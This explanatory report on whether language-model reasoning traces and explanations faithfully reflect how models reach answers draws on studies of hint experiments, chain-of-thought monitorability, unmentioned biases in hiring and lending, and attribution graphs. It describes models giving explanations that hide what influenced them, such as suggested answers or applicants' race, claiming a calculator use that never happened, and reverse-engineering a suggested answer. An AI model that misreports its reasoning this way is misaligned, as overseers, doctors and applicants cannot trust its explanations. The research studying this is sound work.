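Traces should be more informative when the model can't solve the problem without them. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each fragment of text. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a single pass therefore can't carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Filling a hospital rota is one such search. A planner might give Monday night to one nurse, find that nobody is left for Thursday, and go back to try another nurse, without knowing in advance how many attempts this will take. If the model writes down each attempt, later passes can use the results and continue from there, so the text becomes part of the computation.

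Hint experiments are at the other extreme, because a model can copy a professor's suggested answer of C without writing any steps, so its trace can say anything. The acknowledgement rates may therefore make traces look worse than they would on a rota. Shen and colleagues' labels fit this explanation, since the experts found more unfaithful traces on questions that depend heavily on knowledge, including those in biology. Many high-stakes decisions probably resemble those questions more than the rota. For example, a model may recognise a typical case of pneumonia in a single pass, without needing a trace.

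Even when a model needs to write something to reach an answer, the words may not mean what they appear to. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which rows of meaningless dots helped models solve problems they had previously failed. In others, models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Extra text gives a model more passes through its layers, whatever the text contains. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring faithfulness task by task, which would be expensive but would show a hospital whether traces are more reliable for staff rotas than for diagnoses.

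### What developers report in late 2026

AI companies study traces mainly to catch dangerous behaviour by their own systems, so they want to know whether a monitor, usually another language model, can detect that behaviour by reading the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that this is a different question from whether the trace is faithful. A reader can have all the information needed to find an error and still miss it. The researchers asked three language models to judge whether analyses of computer code were correct, partially correct or incorrect, and gave them the code, the full trace and the correct answer. For one model's analyses, the judges matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 53%.

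Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what three leading companies had published by October 2026 and rated all three as reporting only partially on faithfulness. Anthropic publishes a score for unfaithful reasoning alongside its models, and the scores show that the problem persists but is becoming less common in more powerful models. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and its results suggested that Astra's traces were less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing a trace, so fewer of the traces it does write are necessary for the task. Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than past models, although its traces remain legible. The company does not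 report systematically on faithfulness.

Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish the results of several tests, including planted hints, altered traces and paraphrased traces, because no single test detects every failure. None of the three companies does this in full. The companies also define faithfulness differently and rely largely on private tests, so a hospital can't use their reports to choose between models.

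The hospital could run the hint experiment itself by changing the referring doctor's suspected diagnosis in old referral letters, then checking whether the model's answer changes and whether the trace mentions the letter. This requires the original trace, but some companies provide only a summary. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can lose the doubts and changes of direction in the original. If the summary doesn't mention the letter, the hospital can't tell whether the original trace did.

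## Language models giving reasons for judgements about patients and job applicants

Suppose a language model rejects a job applicant and explains that she has too little experience. If this explanation is faithful, the employer can use it to predict how the model will judge other applicants. The model should accept a similar applicant with ten more years of experience, and changing only her name should make no difference.

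### Predicting a model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted an alternative to hint experiments, which stop being informative once models resist the hints. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets. The models had to judge whether patients had heart disease or diabetes, whether breast cancer had returned, whether an employee would soon leave, whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, whether a bank customer would open a fixed-term deposit, and whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Each test had four steps:

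1. The model judges one case and explains its answer.
2. A second language model, the predictor, reads the case, the answer and a similar case. It guesses how the first model will judge the similar case.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model judges the similar case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

Except in the car dilemmas, both cases were existing records that differed in at most two features. Using existing records avoids the impossible people that editing one detail at a time can create. When the researchers tried an older method that edits records this way, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40.

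Five predictors took part, and Mayne and colleagues averaged their results. For a model called Qwen 3 32B, the predictors were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them. They could have improved by at most 28.82 points, so the researchers divided the improvement by this maximum:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

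For Qwen 3 32B, this is (0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118) = 0.1026 / 0.2882, or about 36%. On balance, the explanations eliminated just over a third of the predictors' mistakes. The gain would be 100% if the predictions were perfect, and negative if the explanations caused more mistakes than they eliminated.

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Even a perfect explanation could not have produced a gain of 100%, because the models' answers were not fully consistent. The researchers estimated from repeated runs that the highest possible gain for Qwen 3 32B was 78%. The Qwen models' explanations helped predictors more than their reasoning traces did, although the traces were over five times as long.

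### What the gain measures

An explanation could help a predictor without containing any information about how the model reached its answer. For example, a cardiologist who had never used the model could explain why a patient might have heart disease, and that might help too. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In all five families, predictors gained more from the models' own explanations, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

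In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary for her age and education. In the paired record, the woman had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when given that model's own explanation, and wrong when given the other model's.

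This advantage suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, so most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote them. Some of the benefit may have come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the answer. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. Any good argument for the original answer might have reduced these errors.

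The gain also does not measure whether the model is right. On heart disease, no model judged more than 61% of the patients correctly. Explanations helped predictors most when the model stated high confidence, but those answers were right only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the few answers given with low confidence. Such an explanation might help a doctor predict the model's next diagnosis without helping the doctor diagnose the patient.

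### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. Most large models fell between 6% and 9%. The definition does not require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

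In one of the car dilemmas, the car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it is generally better to stay on course than to swerve into people. In the paired case, the women were in the car and the men were crossing. By the same reasoning, the car should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 also gave inaction as its reason for continuing in the first case, then chose to swerve in the second.

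Both models spared the women each time, although nothing in their explanations suggested that they would. Each model answered each question only once, so either switch could have been due to chance. Studies of hiring have tested for such preferences over many more decisions.

### Names on résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the interview rates were nearly equal. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, consistently favouring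 Black over white candidates and women over men.

Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers removed one possible cause, the language about diversity from the careers page of Meta, one of the companies in the test. Asking for reasoning before the decision made the racial gap disappear in three leading models, but it returned when the researchers added the 10% limit.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the written reasoning for signs of the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet had a gap of 10 to 11 points in one scenario, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. They found no mention of either as a factor in its written reasoning for these résumés.

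Removing names may not solve the problem. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the internal signals that distinguished Black from white names in a separate set of examples. This suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

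*Biases in the Blind Spot* takes a broader approach, because an employer may not know which features to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of many applications for each feature, for example with the name "Neil" in one and "Neila" in the other.
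3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The researchers take the pairs with different decisions and test whether significantly more of them go one way than the other.
5. Another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the feature. The researchers call the bias unmentioned if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of these pairs.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 pairs of résumés and selects only the woman for interview in 60 pairs and only the man in 20. The effect of sex is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points in favour of women. If sex made no difference, the 80 pairs with different decisions should split about evenly, so 60 against 20 is strong evidence of bias. Some of the 80 differences are probably due to chance.

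Arcuschin and colleagues applied the method to seven models, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé and a job description. The table shows the unmentioned effects in percentage points. The ranges cover different ways of signalling the same trait, such as a first name or a pronoun.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None found | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | None found |
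| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None found | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

A model with a result of "none found" may still have treated the two groups differently. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the model's reasoning may have cited the trait, as Grok's often did. In one test involving race, Grok mentioned it in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. When assessing loans, Grok tended to note an applicant's background and dismiss it as irrelevant. The method counts this as a mention, although the background may still have affected the decision.

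The search also found effects that few people would have thought to test for. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking candidates by 4 points, although the job did not require Spanish. Both Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications by 3 to 4 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. A loan officer who read either response alone would probably find it reasonable. Across 2,500 applications, Sonnet approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed when the sentence about religion did.

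These effects are less certain than they look in the table. A third of the biases that the method detected, across hiring, loans and university admissions, have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended feature. The hiring test covered only software engineering, so the advantage for women might shrink or reverse in hiring for nursing jobs. The strict statistical tests probably also missed some real biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected 85% of the planted biases.

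### Why the two kinds of study seem to disagree

Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models hide the influence of protected traits and mostly found none. For each feature, they took the rate of highly misleading explanations when the two cases differed in that feature and divided it by the rate when they did not. In the income task, the ratio was about 1.0 for race, sex and age, but clearly higher for occupation and education. They concluded that models mainly had trouble describing how they used complicated but relevant information.

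A ratio of 1.0 means that explanations were about as misleading when race differed as when it did not, not that they disclosed the effect of race. A small bias also has little effect on the accuracy of predictions. For example, a model might see 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the name, change its recommendation in 40 of them, and never mention names in its explanations. A predictor that trusts the explanations would expect no changes and be right 96% of the time. The explanations would seem reliable on average while hiding all of the bias. The hiring studies can detect such a bias because they vary one trait at a time and count how often decisions change in each direction.

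The tasks also differ in how openly a model can discuss race and sex. Both traits are relevant to a guess about someone's income in 1994, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did mention the pay gap between men and women. In hiring, using these traits is usually illegal, and developers train models not to discriminate, so a model is unlikely to give race as a reason for rejecting someone, whether or not race affected the decision.

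Other results from Mayne and colleagues fit this explanation. The average gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, in which models choose between people by traits such as sex, age and occupation. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on these dilemmas was −30%. The researchers also tried questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. The gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

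Even in the income task, one explanation clearly left out something that affected the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It changed its answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education. The first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both differed between the two women, so this pair doesn't show which one mattered.

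An employer can learn something about how a model weighs experience or qualifications from the model's explanations of its judgements, but should not treat the absence of race from those explanations as evidence of fairness. Running the same applications with different names is a much better test. A rejected applicant usually can't do this because she has only one decision and one explanation. If the explanation mentions only her experience, it gives her no reason to suspect that her name mattered.

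### From predictor models to human readers

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, and these were probably trained on much of the same text as the models they were predicting. The predictors may therefore share assumptions with those models that a doctor or a recruiter does not.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. Participants read a yes-or-no general knowledge question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a changed version of the question. The study used 50 questions, each with seven changed versions. Explanations made both people's and language models' predictions more accurate, and the participants' written comments suggested that they had used the explanations.

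This result is encouraging, but general knowledge questions are very different from medical records. The participants were also told to predict GPT-4's answer and ignore their own opinion. A doctor reads an explanation to decide what is wrong with her patient, so she may skim it or accept it just because it matches her own view.

Explanations may help readers less if they already know a model well. Hong and Roth found that explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Mayne and colleagues found that the two best predictors improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12. A recruiter who has seen hundreds of recommendations from a model might resemble the stronger predictors, although neither study tested this.

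### Training models to give faithful reasons

Ordinary training may already help. Mayne and colleagues measured the gain for copies of Olmo 3 from successive stages of training. The gain did not improve while the model was learning to predict text, but it rose in later stages, when the model learned to follow instructions and solve problems, and reached 34.3% for the final large version. But training a model to reason may not make it mention its biases. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unmentioned biases on loan applications in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as in a related model that had not had this training.

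Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to produce faithful reasoning traces. They asked a model each question with and without a hint. A second language model read the trace from the hinted version and guessed the first model's answer to the version without the hint. If the guess was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to describe the hint's influence correctly. The researchers then trained it to produce traces that led to correct guesses and avoid those that did not. The method penalised traces that falsely reported the hint's influence as well as traces that omitted it, so a model could not succeed by reporting that influence every time.

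In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it was not. Before training, the model agreed with her. Its trace included her opinion but gave other grounds for the answer, with no acknowledgement that her opinion had affected it. After training, the model first wrote in its trace that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The trace had become more faithful, but the model was still adjusting its answer to match her opinion.

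The method worked well on hints. On one set of logic questions, the share of hint-influenced answers that a reader could identify from the trace rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training was also far more effective than instructing the models to give faithful reasons. But the improvement was small for hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. A score combining detection and false alarms rose only from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option.

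The results were also much weaker without hints. When Hase and Potts trained models on ordinary variations of a question, predictions of the models' answers improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers had become easier to predict. Training on one kind of change did not improve results on the other. The training may therefore do little for hiring unless it includes résumés with changed names. Even then, a name that changes 4% of recommendations would provide far fewer examples to learn from than the hints, which changed 35% of one model's answers.

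## Tracing the computation inside a language model

Planted hints and altered résumés can show that something influenced a language model's answer, but not how the model got from the input to the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining the calculations inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024.

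Researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. Asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers found a different computation inside the network. One route estimated the sum at about 92. Another used only the last digits, because the model had memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

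Haiku's explanation is sound, because carrying the 1 is a correct way to add and anyone can use it to check the sum, but it is not faithful to how Haiku computed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to add by a separate process. The same could be true of diagnosis, which textbooks also explain at length.

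Barez and colleagues classify this as an omission, meaning the explanation is incomplete but not false. That seems generous, because Haiku's explanation includes a carrying step that does not appear in the researchers' account of the computation. Barez and colleagues agree that nobody could have detected the mismatch from the text alone.

### How to make an attribution graph

The researchers call their map of the routes to an answer an attribution graph. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a part made of artificial neurons, which processes the information at each word. The neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this in six steps:

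1. They train a substitute for the neurons, made of units called features. The training penalises the substitute for differing from the real neurons and for using many features at once, which encourages each feature to represent one thing. Haiku's substitute has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each word or word fragment.
2. They label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. For addition, they also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.
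3. They run one prompt, keep the attention part as it was in the original model, and add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the real neurons. The output now matches exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.
4. They calculate how much each active feature influences the others and the answer.
5. They remove the least influential features and group similar ones by hand. Removing nine-tenths of the graph's elements typically loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained.
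6. They change features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The calculation in the fourth step is simple:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

For example, if the feature for "6 + 9" has an activation of 4 and its connection to the feature for "the sum ends in 5" has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the second feature's input. The total of all these contributions determines whether the second feature becomes active.

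The sixth step is necessary because the graph describes the substitute, which may not work like the original. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Its estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact, which supports the idea of separate routes. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then have produced 92, as if both numbers had ended in 6, but the model answered 91. The graph was therefore right about the general structure but not about every detail.

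### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, although it cannot calculate that cosine directly. They told it that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out its steps, gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. The real cosine is about 0.755, so the result should have been about 3.8.

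Without the suggestion, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, although the researchers' method could have missed one. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate, by working out the square root of 64.

The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the written steps always led to the new suggestion, while on the square root the model always reached the correct answer. Like other hint experiments, this test requires no access to the network's internals. The graph also shows which step the model invented and how, but not why the model used the suggestion, because that depended on the attention part.

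### More than one route to an answer

In another example, Haiku completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also included a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so saying that the model worked out which state Dallas is in would be a true but incomplete explanation.

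Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied. When there are parallel routes, an explanation that names only one cause can mislead even if that cause is real. Suppose a language model refuses a loan whenever the evidence against the applicant reaches 10. Her low income contributes 12 through one route and her postcode contributes 12 through another, so the model would still refuse her if either one were removed.

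| Routes left in place | Evidence against her | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | 24 | Refuse |
| Postcode only | 12 | Refuse |
| Income only | 12 | Refuse |
| Neither | 0 | Approve |

When either of two routes through a model is enough to produce an output, an investigator who suppresses one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Similarly, a lending model might refuse an applicant for either her low income or her postcode. If the lender tells her only that her income was too low, that was enough for a refusal, but the model will refuse her again because of her postcode even if she finds a better-paid job.

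### What the graphs leave out

The researchers selected successful examples to publish. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the computation is missing from the trace because the substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues report an error of 21.7% in reproducing the output of Haiku's neurons. Without the corrections, a substitute for a smaller model gave the same next word or word fragment as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. For one malicious request with scrambled spelling, the corrections accounted for almost all the computation on the scrambled words, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

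The graphs also omit how attention decides which information to move. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly picked B, 1945. The graph showed that the model had marked B as the correct option, but not how it had identified B. This gap is serious for multiple-choice medical questions.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. If it invents a fact about that person, part of the explanation is that those features are no longer active. A doctor who wants to know why a model did not consider sepsis would have a similar problem, because the relevant features might be among the millions missing from the graph.

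Tracing a model's computation is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. A patient's record may contain thousands of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, but checking it can take longer.

A more basic problem is that the substitute can produce the right output through the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a small artificial network whose true computation is known. If the network computes B from A and then C from B, the substitute may compute C directly from A. The penalty for using many features can encourage this, because skipping B uses one fewer. Evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

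### Patterns that could appear by chance

With 30 million features to choose from, researchers might find a convincing story even where there is nothing to explain. Choosing which test results to use can add to this risk. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at different layers and used the layer with the largest effect. If a meaningless group of features has a 5% chance of seeming to work at any one layer, and the results from 18 layers are independent, the chance that it seems to work in at least one is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. Results from neighbouring layers are probably related, which would lower this figure, but picking the layer with the largest effect still exaggerates the intervention's effect.

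As a precaution, the Anthropic researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of an intervention. A specific wrong answer such as 98 is also hard to dismiss as luck. But they did not register their hypotheses in advance, and labels can be wrong. Even in addition, where they could check a feature on every possible sum, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had thought the "6 + 9" feature detected any sum ending in 5. Researchers have no complete set of cases for checking a feature that seems to represent a disease.

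One useful control would be to repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling, on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for heatmaps.

### Newer methods

Anthropic's method can now be used on other developers' models. In May 2025, the company released free software for making attribution graphs of popular models whose weights are public (Anthropic, 2025). Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, have replicated and extended the work.

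Other researchers have tried to build language models that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, which left far fewer connections to follow. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform a given task. On simple tasks, these parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Deleting them severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

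*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for the meaning of single weights. It finds meanings for a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models, but far less often in an ordinary model used as a control. The procedure therefore does not find explanations everywhere, which partly answers the statistical objection. But the models are small, and a hospital cannot make an existing model sparse by deleting most of its weights. Gao and colleagues have experimented with "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, which may eventually help.

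In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed a way to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace* (2026), their "Jacobian lens" measures how internal activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. The lens can therefore detect a concept before the model writes it, and perhaps even if the model never does. But the researchers argue that most processing takes place outside this set of concepts. Haiku's method of addition may be an example, since the model did not describe it when asked. If the researchers are right, a list of the concepts that a model could mention would omit much of what determined its answer.

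Following one concept chosen in advance takes less work. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) compared a small model's internal activity on safe and unsafe requests and used the average difference as a signal for safety. They then inserted errors into the model's reasoning traces and followed the signal step by step. In easy cases the signal soon recovered, which suggests that the model was not using the written steps. In hard cases the change lasted, but some lasting change was to be expected because the researchers had defined hard cases as those in which inserted errors affected the answer. A similar signal for race might help an employer investigate a hiring model, but it would not reveal an influence that nobody had thought to look for.

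### Explaining one diagnosis or one refusal

These methods have come closest to a medical decision in a case that Lindsey and colleagues wrote for Haiku. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked the model which other symptom to check, and it answered visual disturbances. Its graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to reduced appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

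Unlike the written explanation, the graph for this answer gives a doctor evidence that the suspected diagnosis actually affected the question. But this was a textbook case, and a less obvious one was harder to interpret. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Its written reasons were sensible, but in the graph, the features for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was really comparing that diagnosis with heart failure. They caution that their tools do not make it safe to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

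Credit decisions would be no easier to trace. At two hours each, tracing 1,000 refusals would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, and might produce useful accounts of only 250. A lender could avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, since most of its data comes in tables. If it rents a language model whose weights are secret, it can't trace the decisions at all.

So nobody can rely on these methods today to explain a particular patient's diagnosis or applicant's rejection. They are more useful to an engineer who can choose a few suspicious cases and spend days on them. If the graph for a triage decision contains features that represent the patient's insurance, she can change the insurance in thousands of old records and see how often the decision changes. She should run the same test even if the graph contains none, because Lindsey and colleagues warn that their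 method could easily miss the part of the computation that matters.

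## Correct diagnoses with incorrect reasoning

A doctor who can't trace a model's computation may still be able to check its diagnosis by reading the reasoning it gives. For this purpose, the reasoning has to be sound, but it doesn't have to describe the computation faithfully. Several research teams have asked clinicians to grade models' reasoning, including the reasoning behind correct answers.

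### Image quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 quiz questions from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each question has a medical image and five possible answers. The researchers told the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer.

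Nine physicians each answered the questions in one specialty, first from memory and then with reference sources. They then compared GPT-4V's response to each question with the journal's official answer and explanation, and graded each part of the response as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians working from memory, a difference that could be due to chance. With reference sources, the physicians answered 95.2% correctly. But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers (about 60 of 169) had a flaw in at least one part of the explanation.

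| Part of the explanation | Flawed when the answer was correct | Agreement between graders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% | 0.47 |
| Medical knowledge | 8.9% | 0.56 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 0.70 |

Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each call 80% of explanations correct and 20% flawed. If they assigned those grades at random, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If they agree 84% of the time, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Jin and colleagues measured kappa on only the 34 general internal medicine questions. The main results depend on one physician's judgement per question.

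The flaws varied in seriousness. GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not identify that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In a question about an abnormal pupil, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to exclude a similar-looking condition with a very different cause. A doctor would need that reason to tell the two conditions apart.

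GPT-4V may sometimes have misread an image and still answered correctly because it didn't need the image. *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination* reports that the model answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and that adding the images did not improve its accuracy. GPT-4V may also have memorized some answers, since the journal publishes its quizzes online. Nwadike and colleagues warn that a reasoning test can end up measuring memorization if its questions were in the training data.

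Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' explanations, so their study can't show whether they give flawed reasons for correct answers less often than the AI model does.

### The claim that 68% of a model's reasoning was wrong

In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on whether patients with joint pain at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, had rheumatoid arthritis. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, cites the study as showing that a reasoning model made diagnoses with 95% accuracy, but 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

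The original study does not support the survey's claim. None of the six models was a reasoning model, and the diagnosis prompts told them to write only the diagnosis. Another prompt supplied a diagnosis and asked for reasons, so those reasons could not have influenced the diagnosis. The study covered 60 patients, but experts graded the explanations for only ten, and the main text does not report how well the experts agreed.

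It is also unclear what the 68% refers to, because Maharana and colleagues apply it to fragments of text in their introduction and to whole explanations in their conclusion. In their detailed results, which cover four setups each for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the experts rated an average of 30% of explanations as correct, but the other 70% include explanations with only minor flaws. For Gemini, slightly under half had a major flaw.

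The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that diagnosed every patient in the database with rheumatoid arthritis would have been right about 85% of the time. Some of the published patient records also listed a previous diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, which a model could have repeated.

The study contains examples of bad reasoning. The prompt included the fact that pain from rheumatoid arthritis gets worse after rest and improves with activity. One 45-year-old woman had the opposite pattern, yet GPT-4o listed it as evidence for rheumatoid arthritis. She did have the disease, but a rheumatologist could see from the text that this was a bad reason for the diagnosis.

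*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, tested newer models, including reasoning models, on 50 new cases. A consultant rheumatologist and two fellows independently graded the explanations. DeepSeek R1 had the highest accuracy, 82%, and 28 of its 50 explanations were correct. If both figures come from the same setup, at least 13 of its 41 correct diagnoses lacked a fully correct explanation. The number of correct explanations ranged from six for QwQ, a reasoning model, to 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the earlier study had also tested. This is better evidence than the earlier study that correct diagnoses can come with flawed reasons, although the abstract does not report how well the graders agreed. The diagnostic accuracy was again unimpressive, since 84% of the patients in the database had the disease.

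### Clinicians' grades for newer models

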